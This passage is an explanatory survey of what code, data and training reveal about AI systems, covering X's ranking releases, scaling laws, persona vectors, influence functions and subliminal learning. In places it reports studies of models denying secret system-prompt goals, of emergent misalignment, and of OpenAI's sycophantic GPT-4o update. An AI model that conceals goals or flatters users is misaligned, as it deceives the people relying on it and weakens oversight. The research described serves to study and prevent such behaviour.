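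Narrow training can also improve behaviour beyond the task it covers. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. The researchers then gave the model longer tasks in which its system prompt set a goal and told it to keep that goal secret. One goal was to book flights only with a particular airline, even though they cost more. When asked directly, the original model denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and it rarely claimed to have one when it did not.

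The examples never mentioned secret goals. But they changed only what the model admitted, and it carried out the secret goals about as often as before. Those goals came from written instructions, so the experiment does not show that a model would reveal a goal it acquired in training.

### The same answers under a different instruction

The teaching control suggests that the context of an answer during training can determine what a model learns from it. Tan and colleagues turned this into a method they call inoculation prompting. They fine-tune the model on examples with an added system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the prompt when they test the model.

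In the simplest case, a model trained on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. It then answered in Spanish and capitals even when people asked it about other subjects in English. The researchers then put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the questions and answers unchanged. When tested without that sentence, the model trained this way answered in English but often still used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

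Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the answers less surprising to the model, so that training has less to change. With the same logarithmic loss as in microgpt, a Spanish answer to which the model gives a probability of 1 per cent has a loss of about 4.6, and training pushes the weights strongly towards Spanish. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 90 per cent, the loss is only about 0.1. (These are illustrative figures, and a real model's loss adds up over many pieces of text.)

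The same method works on emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and on two other data sets that cause broad misbehaviour, with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example. When tested without this prompt, the resulting models gave far fewer misaligned answers than models trained without it, but they still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

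The effect depends on what the added words mean. A prompt that described the flaws in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that did not mention them had no such effect. In another test, Tan and colleagues taught a smaller model that an assistant called Alice always writes in capitals. An instruction that relied on this association could act as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. Two developers could therefore run the same program on the same examples and get different results because of what their models had learned earlier.

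The model keeps some of what it learned after the prompt is removed. The system prompt "You write insecure code" could still lead an inoculated model to give broadly misaligned answers, although that sentence had not appeared in training and does not ask for such answers. Models from the teaching control reacted similarly, which is part of why Tan and colleagues regard a teaching context as a form of inoculation. They cannot fully explain these reactions.

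In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) prepared a model with 120 billion weights before fine-tuning it. They invented a symbol and trained the model on documents that described AI systems giving harmful advice in a special mode marked by the symbol, and behaving well otherwise. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in that mode. When they tested it without the symbol, it gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model without this preparation. On tests of other misbehaviour, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. A third model had the same system prompt during fine-tuning but was not trained on the documents, and it misbehaved about as much as the unprepared one.

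The preparation did not stop harmless features of the examples from spreading. When the risky advice was in German, for example, the model tended to answer other questions in German too.

Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, prevented risky advice better than the new method and did about as well on the other tests. The new method also gave unreliable results with models of 30 billion and 550 billion weights from the same family. Even in the model where it worked best, prompts resembling those from fine-tuning brought back some of the misbehaviour when the symbol was absent.

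## What does source code tell a reader about a trained system?

Identical code can produce very different networks, but the code is the part of a trained system that people understand best. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the code's brevity. They argue that a few screens of code define a network that recognises objects or plays Go, and students learn what the lines do. Nobody can tell from the weights how the network chooses one Go move over another.

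### Tic-tac-toe, Go and compression

Lillicrap and Kording hold that people have so far meaningfully understood only things they can describe compactly. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play in tic-tac-toe. Nobody knows a short list of rules that does the same for Go, although players have long tried to distil the game into books. Any short list would leave out many rules that could still improve play. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable Go games at about 10¹⁶⁰⁰. If each fact about a game ruled out half of the remaining possibilities, it would take about 5,300 facts to narrow them down to one.

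Researchers have also found it hard to compress image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people still cannot read the compressed networks. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the complexity of the world the photographs show. An adult knows that balloons are rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no shorter principle implies these facts.

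The number of possible games of Go is weak evidence by itself that Go has no short winning rule, because a game can be enormous and still have one. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning method is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. From piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the right move is to take two from the first pile, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. The same rule works for piles of a million. Long study of Go has produced no such rule, which is better evidence that Go lacks one.

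A Go program also differs from a balloon classifier in where its information comes from. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 only by playing against itself, as two matchbox machines can learn by playing each other. A classifier's training code contains no facts about balloons, so those have to come from outside the code.

A reader of short code does learn how to build and alter such systems. Lillicrap and Kording note that someone who has only the architecture and weights of a finished classifier can do little with it beyond its existing task. Someone who knows the architecture, loss function and learning rule can train a similar network for another task, as users of microgpt do when they replace the names it trains on with other words. If learning stalls, that person can check how active the network's units are and adjust the step size. But they still cannot predict from this knowledge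 whether the finished network will label a particular photograph a cat.

Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, discusses this way of describing networks and suspects that shorter descriptions of the trained network also exist. She cites a study whose method could predict as many as 95 per cent of a network's weights from the remaining 5 per cent, and a training method that finds equally good networks with a fraction of the weights. These results reduce the number of weights a reader would have to study, but not enough to make them readable, since 5 per cent of 1.4 million weights is still 70,000 numbers. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that researchers may one day find a language in which people can describe trained networks compactly.

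### What the code fixes whatever the weights

Source code is enough to establish the facts about a trained system that hold for every possible set of weights. To find these facts, a reader can imagine replacing the trained weights with random numbers and ask what would still be true.

Different training would not change the range of possible outputs. Lindsay describes a standard image classifier as having one unit in its last layer for each category. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had a thousand categories, so it would give one of those thousand labels to any picture, even one that none of them fits.

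The code and its settings also limit how much the system can take into account at once. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published code for the neural network that ranks posts in its main feed. According to *Phoenix*, the guide to this network, a small version takes in 127 items of a user's history. A post that the user liked 200 items ago is not included, so it can affect the ranking only if it already influenced the weights during training.

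Convolutional networks, which Lindsay reviews, have a built-in symmetry because they apply the same small filter at every location in a picture. Take a row of pixels and a filter that computes ax + by for each pair of neighbours x and y. On the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, the results are 0, 5b, 5a + 5b and 5a + 5b. If the pattern moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 and the results become 0, 0, 5b and 5a + 5b. The results also move one place to the right, whatever values training gives a and b. Later layers can undo this, so the trained classifier may still label the two pictures differently.

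The code for X's ranker guarantees that its predictions about a post do not depend on which other posts are in the same batch, because it prevents the posts from influencing one another inside the network. A post's final score can still depend on the posts around it, since X (2026) describes a later step that lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, therefore goes too far in concluding that a post gets the same score regardless of the surrounding content. To know whether a guarantee about one component holds for the final output, a reader has to follow the code through the later steps.

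Hand-written filters are easier to read. Before the network scores any posts, X's code removes those by authors the user has blocked, so they stay out whatever the network's weights are. The program around a language model also limits which tools the model can use. If the program has a function for reading files but none for deleting them, the model can write a request to delete a file, but nothing will carry it out. This limit fails if the program has a security flaw or also offers a tool that runs any command.

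The code also contains the loss function, but a network with random weights would score badly on it. A reader can learn from the loss function what training works towards, but the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels show how little that can reveal about the result. The code also gives the number of weights, which is one of the quantities that scaling laws use to forecast a model's average loss.

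### A limit on one pass through a transformer

Researchers have proved a less obvious limit for transformers, the architecture behind current language models and X's ranker. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes a weighted average of information from other positions for every position in the text, an operation called attention, and then processes each result separately. It handles all positions in parallel, so a longer text adds parallel computation but no layers.

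*The Parallelism Tradeoff*, a 2023 paper by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, compares transformers with threshold circuits, which consist of gates that each output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. It considers transformers that have a fixed number of layers and, for an input of n tokens, store their numbers to a precision of at most some multiple of log n bits. The paper proves that a threshold circuit of fixed depth, whose size grows no faster than a power of n, can compute the same output as any such transformer.

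The critical step in the proof is the averaging, which requires summing n numbers. Threshold gates can add n short numbers in a fixed number of stages, however large n is. The remaining work at each position involves only about log n bits and also takes a fixed number of stages. Each layer therefore has a fixed depth, and so does the whole stack.

If a widely believed conjecture is true, no single transformer can find the output of the last gate in a list of logic gates in one pass, for lists of every length. Each gate gets its inputs from earlier ones, so a computer can solve the task quickly by working down the list. But the task is as hard as any that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a power of the input's length, n. A computer whose memory grows only as log n can simulate the circuits in the theorem. If one transformer could solve the task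 for lists of every length in a single pass, every problem solvable in polynomial time would need only that much memory. Most specialists believe this is false, but nobody has proved it.

It also concerns inputs of unlimited length. A large enough transformer might solve the task for every list of 100 gates, and real models have a maximum input length anyway. The restriction to a single pass matters even more in practice, because a language model runs a new pass for every token it writes. It can write down each gate's output in turn and look up earlier values when it needs them. In a later paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with enough intermediate steps of this kind, transformers can solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. This means that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

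### X's recommendation code

Twitter first published code for its recommendation system on 31 March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Trained models predicted the probability p that a user would like a post, repost it, reply to it or react in some other way. The system multiplied each probability by a weighting m and added up the results:

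score = Σ m · p

People at Twitter chose the weightings, whereas the weights inside the models came from training. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), a reply was worth 27 reposts. Twitter soon replaced the published figures. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives about −369 for a report to the moderators.

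Suppose the models give a post a 10 per cent chance of a like, 2 per cent of a repost and 1 per cent of a reply. Its score is then 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205. If they also give a 0.1 per cent chance that the user will report the post, the score falls by 0.369 and becomes negative. The formula shows a reader how much a report matters, but not which posts the models expect users to report. Twitter did not publish the trained models or their data, and Narayanan writes that doing so would have violated users' privacy. For most kinds of rule violation, Twitter also withheld the code used to train the detection models.

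Even the weightings were missing from the code. Twitter stored them elsewhere because it changed them often, and published them separately. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the code contains only a placeholder of 0.0 for each weighting, with a permitted range from −10,000 to 10,000. A reader could not tell from these lines alone whether a likely reply raised or lowered a post's score.

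The code did reveal that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warns that the effect on how many people see a post could be smaller or larger than that, because reach depends on how users react to the post and how the system then responds. He adds that data matter much more than code in such systems, because two models trained on the same data by different algorithms generally behave more alike than two trained by the same algorithm on different data. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers fit this, since randomising the labels changed their accuracy on new images more than changing the architecture did.

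In January 2026, X published the code of a new system that ranks posts with a transformer adapted from the language model Grok-1. According to the guide to the code, X has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." Programmers used to choose what the system calculated about users and posts, but the new network learns what matters from users' histories of likes, replies and other actions.

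X's 2023 formula for scoring posts used predicted probabilities, as the 2026 version does, and *the-algorithm*, the repository for the older system, lists a neural network for ranking posts. The 2026 version removed much of the hand-written material around the network. This is a smaller change than the one Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, described to Engadget. He said the older system calculated scores from actual numbers of likes, shares and replies, while the new one uses the chance that a user will like or share a post.

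A reader of the January code could still learn the order of the stages and what the filters do. The filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts with words the user has muted and, as Engadget reports, posts more than a day old. The system predicts 15 actions, including dwelling on a post while scrolling, which the 2023 formula apparently left out. Likes and reposts count in a post's favour, and blocks and reports count against it.

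X withheld the numerical weightings this time, "for security reasons". PPC Land also found no trained model, no training data and no code for ranking advertisements, which Elon Musk had promised to include. It reports that the release lacked tests and runnable examples, but the file list in *x-algorithm/phoenix* (2026) contains two scripts for running the network and at least one test file. Without trained weights, the scripts cannot show how X ranks anything.

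Some critics argue that preferences once visible in the code have moved into the weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes the researcher Gregor Wiedemann, who says that earlier versions openly contained preferences for Musk's posts. He believes that the trained model now favours right-wing extremist content because angry and insulting posts attract many reactions. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* similarly argues that a trained model can rank posts with links lower even though no line of code penalises them. A network trained on reactions could learn either bias, but testing these claims requires the trained model or records of what it showed people, not just the January code.

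### The later releases

Two later releases filled some of the gaps.

| Release | Numerical weightings | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | published separately from the code | none |
| January 2026 | withheld | none |
| May 2026 | withheld | a small model that anyone can run |
| August 2026 | published | a ranker that anyone can run, apparently without the live system's weights |

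The May package is about 3 gigabytes and contains a small model. X trained it on the same kind of live data as the production system, then froze it at a single point. The production system is larger and keeps training. (X's two guides give different sizes for the small model, two layers with a width of 256 in one and four layers with a width of 128 in the other.) In each of the model's two stages, finding posts and ranking them, the transformer's weights take up 3 megabytes, while the learned numbers that represent users, posts and authors take up 1.4 gigabytes, more than 400 times as much.

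This model allows experiments that reading the code cannot replace. *Phoenix* explains how to edit an example history of three sports posts, run the program and see the predicted probability of each action for the posts it selects. Someone could change one item in the history and measure how the ranking changes. But the supplied collection contains about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour period, so it is of little use for checking Wiedemann's claim about political content. The larger, constantly changing production model may also give different rankings.

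Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, citing a TechCrunch article, reports that the August release is 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and includes the weightings. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders could run some of the systems, including the ranker. However, *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists the live ranker's trained weights among the missing parts. It also reports that X replaced several cut-off values with 9.99. Kumari writes in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that, to stop spammers from learning to avoid them, X withheld the Grok-based systems that predict rule violations.

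X also began testing a page where some users can see whether it has labelled their accounts or posts in ways that may limit their visibility. Users can learn from the code what a label does, but they need a record from the running system to find out whether their own post has one.

The published weightings keep changing. Mick tracks each release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* and reports that the weighting for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and later to −55.72. At the last value, one predicted "not interested" cancels about 79 likes predicted with the same probability. Mick also found a new rule that stops counting predicted replies for posts that push people to reply. He could not tell whether the rule was in force, because one of the switches controlling it was missing from the public code.

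### What laws and open-source bodies ask for

The European Union's AI Act makes source code a last resort for regulators checking high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 74 gives national supervisory authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as they need it for their work. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

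Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, if the provider's information is insufficient or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. But an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements that Article 74 is used to enforce. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

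Neither article mentions weights. A regulator who received the training script and data under Article 74, but not the weights, would still need to repeat the training to get a comparable model, and a new seed could change how that model behaves on unusual inputs. Under Annex VII of the Act, however, an outside body certifying a system before sale can get access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", if other means fail. Auditors can learn different things from inspecting a system's weights than from questioning it.

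The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, requires more than code. Developers must publish all the code and the parameters under terms that let others use, study, modify and share them. They must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The description must cover where the data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and filtered them.

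Developers do not have to publish the data itself, and some free-software advocates objected to this when the definition appeared. The Initiative's reason is that some data, such as medical records, cannot legally be shared. But without the data, nobody can repeat the original training run or search the examples for the source of a particular behaviour. Publishing the weights at least lets others study the same model instead of an equivalent one. X's January release fell short of the definition because it included neither the weights nor a description of the data.

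Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. They consider it insufficient partly because it is hard to predict what code will do, a difficulty that Rice's theorem makes unavoidable in general. Chance is another problem, because a lottery organiser may be able to run flawless code repeatedly and announce only the result they like, and a reader of the code will not detect the fraud. Outsiders also need to know that the organisation uses the code it has published, a concern that Slashdot commenters raised about X's August release. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports no sign that the parts published in 2023 were inauthentic, but that is one expert's impression.

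Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography can provide some of the same assurance. An organisation first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one exact rule without revealing the rule. After each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the committed rule produced the decision while the rule and the personal data stay secret. A lottery organiser can likewise commit to the random seed before entries close, so that they cannot pick a convenient one afterwards.

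These methods prove that an organisation applied the same rule to everyone, but the rule may still be unfair. If X committed to its ranker in this way, users could confirm that X had ranked their feeds with that ranker and its trained weights, and had not secretly boosted an account by other means. They would still not know whether the ranker had learned to favour angry posts.

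## Can behaviour be predicted or traced from the training conditions?

A developer who has the data, rewards and settings as well as the source code can try to predict how a system will behave before training it, or try to trace a behaviour back to its cause afterwards. Tracing is easier in one respect, because the investigator already knows which behaviour to look for, whereas someone making a prediction has to pick it out from everything the system might do.

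### Predicting the average loss

Developers can forecast a large language model's average loss quite accurately. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted a formula to their final losses. Such a formula is known as a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. L is the average loss per token, the same logarithmic loss as in microgpt. Some loss, E, would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can always guess how a text continues. The second term is the extra loss from limited weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

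Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann's team used their results to train a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and about 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

At this loss, the model typically assigns a probability of about 14 per cent to the token that actually comes next. Doubling the text would multiply the last term by 0.78 and reduce the loss by only 0.017.

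These constants correct the ones that Hoffmann and colleagues published. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original runs from the positions and colours of points in a chart, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. One reason was rounding, especially of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The other was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, and so stopped before it reached the best fit.

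The unrounded 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla, which is fairly close. But the 2022 constants imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per weight to get the most from a computing budget, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this way of fitting the formula as widely used.

An accurate forecast of the average loss is little help in predicting particular behaviours. Suppose that two models have the same loss except on the one token in 1,000 that concerns some topic, where one model's loss is higher by 5. That is enough to cut the probability it gives the correct token from 50 per cent to 0.3 per cent. But the average losses differ by only 0.005, which is less than the error of about 0.01 in the losses that Besiroglu's team read from the chart.

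The formula also takes only two sizes as inputs. It gives the same prediction for every seed, although the models that van der Wal and colleagues compared, trained from ten different seeds, often gave different answers to individual questions. The content of the training text can affect the prediction only through the fitted constants. The formula describes the model before fine-tuning, which can change the model's behaviour with a few thousand examples.

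### Predicting a change of character

In 2025, Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, a method for predicting how fine-tuning on a particular dataset will change a behavioural trait, such as a tendency to flatter. The method uses a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies the method to altruism in a model with 7 billion weights. The researchers collected pairs of answers to the same questions, one altruistic and one not. Another model scored every answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and they kept the pairs in which the first answer scored at least 50 and the second scored less. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of an answer. The persona vector is the average difference between the altruistic activations, P, and the others, N:

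v = average of (P − N)

A developer can forecast a dataset's effect by running the original model over the dataset's answers and over the model's own answers to the same questions, then comparing how far the two sets of activations lie along v. Suppose a layer has only two activations. If altruistic answers average (3, 1) and selfish ones (1, 1), then v is the difference, (2, 0), and only the first number matters. If the model's own answers average (1.5, 1) and the dataset's average (2.5, 4), the dataset's answers lie further along v, so fine-tuning on them should make the model more altruistic.

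*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. It also cites the hypothesis that emergent misalignment spreads so widely because gradient descent reduces the loss faster by moving along a persona vector than by learning only the narrow behaviour.

This kind of forecast requires the starting model's weights as well as the dataset. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in pre-training, and that vectors from those early stages can still steer the finished chat model.

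In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) compared other ways of forecasting such side effects. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the change in each of 23 other traits. Then they calculated the rank correlation between each forecast and the measured changes, which is 1 if the forecast puts the changes in the right order and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

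| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| Predictions by the language model Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Known correlations between the traits in people | about 0.32 |
| The effect in reverse (how training trait B changes trait A) | 0.18 |

The best forecast came from training another model the same way and observing the result. Reasoning about the traits worked less well, and some results contradicted it. For example, training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, which human psychology would not suggest. The training method also matters. When Hunter's team trained the traits by reward, the side effects had a correlation of only 0.42 with those from fine-tuning on examples. They ran each combination once, so the random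 seed may explain some of the mismatch.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when fine-tuning changes all of a model's layers, the rate at which the model shows a persona on its training topics often has a consistent relationship with the rate on other topics. A developer could use this relationship to predict the rate on other topics, but only after training a model and measuring the rate on the training topics. The relationship also depends on which layers fine-tuning can change.

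### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a verbal habit to a reward. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to check for those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this did not seem alarming at the time.

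Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found them concentrated in one of the personalities that users could choose. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, but the part OpenAI quotes does not mention creatures.

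The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reward training. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them.

Developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, so it did not explain why the words also appeared without the prompt. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread beyond the condition in which it was rewarded. Later training could then have strengthened the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples. If those answers contain the words, the next model learns to use them more and produces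 more examples that contain them. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and suspiciously many of "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes as beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

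All of this is OpenAI's own account, and an outsider would need the company's usage records, reward scores and training data to check it. OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test of the explanation. It also does not explain why a reward for nerdy writing favoured goblins.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had given a much less precise explanation of another fault. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. It started to withdraw the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

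OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery.

Adding user ratings to a model's reward can change which answers training favours. In an invented example, the main reward gives a frank answer 1 and a flattering answer 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. With the main reward alone, training favours frankness. If the two rewards count equally, the frank answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery. To foresee the change, a developer would have to know how the rewards are weighted and how each scores the answers the model actually writes.

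OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and a small trial mostly suggested that users liked the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI could count uses of the word "goblin" and compare the scores of answers with and without it. Flattery is harder to count. OpenAI calls its explanation of the flattery an early assessment, and it did not measure how much each change contributed.

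### Influence functions

Training data attribution is a more general way to trace behaviour, and it does not depend on a distinctive word. Its methods estimate how a model's output would change if developers removed a particular training example and retrained the model. Actually retraining the model for each example is rarely practical. Even for microgpt, whose default run uses 1,000 names and takes about a minute, repeating the run without each name in turn would take nearly 17 hours.

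Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

z is a training example and z′ is the query, the text whose loss the investigator wants to explain. ∇L(z) is the list of slopes of the loss on z, one for each weight. H, the Hessian, is a table of how each slope of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives the direction in which the weights would shift if z counted for less. Multiplying the result by ∇L(z′) shows how that shift would affect the loss on the query. A positive score means this loss would rise without z, so z helped the model predict the query.

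The one-weight learner shows how the estimate works. If it trains on the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4), its weight settles at 11/5 = 2.2. The slope of the loss on the first pair is (2.2 − 3) × 1 = −0.8, and H is the average of x², or 2.5. Since the first pair is half of the data, the estimated effect of removing it is ½ × (−0.8)/2.5 = −0.16, which gives a weight of 2.04. Retraining on the second pair alone gives exactly 2. The estimated change is too small because the calculation treats H as fixed, although removing one of only two pairs changes H considerably.

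For a model the size of nanochat, H would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations. GradSim leaves H out and measures how similar the slopes for z and z′ are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from correlations among the slopes. K-FAC, in theory the most faithful, builds an approximate H for each layer from smaller tables.

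The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training neural networks before that point. It considers one example at a time, so it can miss the effect of a group. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, removing any one of them may change nothing, just as disabling one of two interchangeable pieces of code in an Avida organism does no harm.

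Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high scores go to the right examples. They trained models resembling GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained others on the same text without the sentences that could teach a particular grammatical rule or fact. When only the model trained on the full text answered a question correctly, the removed sentences had presumably made the difference. The researchers then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences were of the kind they had removed.

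The share was as high as 86 per cent for the rule that allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", only 30 per cent for the rule behind "the boy hurt himself", and at most 35 per cent for facts such as capital cities. An ordinary keyword search did better on "himself", with 100 per cent, but worse on facts.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top-scoring sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19 per cent mentioned both. This pattern may partly reflect how the model learns, since it still got many facts right after the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both. But some fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", also scored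 highly, probably because of how the method adjusts for the size of the slopes.

These figures come from small models and a single seed. They also rely on comparing the correct sentence with a known incorrect one, which someone investigating a real chatbot may not have.

Testing the estimates against retraining takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026) removed 50 examples from the training data of a small GPT-2 model, one at a time, and repeated each run with 50 seeds to average out chance, which took 2,550 training runs including those on the full data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a standard test that needs less computation, comparing the predictions with the results of training on 100 random halves of the data. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes ordinary influence functions as comparatively inaccurate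 for models with very many weights and proposes a correction.

### Traits that the data do not mention

Even if attribution finds the right examples, a person may see nothing in them that explains the behaviour. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model, with a system prompt stating that it loves cats, continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything else. A "student" model that starts with the same weights then trains on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked afterwards for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

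Cloud and colleagues found this only when teacher and student shared a starting point. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a student with the teacher's original weights moves towards the teacher when it trains on the teacher's outputs, whatever those outputs are about. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for a skill. Students with the same base model as the teacher improved at counting letters by up to 32.5 percentage points after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for a control.

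A shared starting point now seems to help a lot, but not to be strictly necessary, for a student model to pick up its teacher's preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small teacher models a favourite animal and compared their students with control students that had learned from unbiased teachers. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 per cent of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models started from different weights and saw their training text in a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 percentage points.

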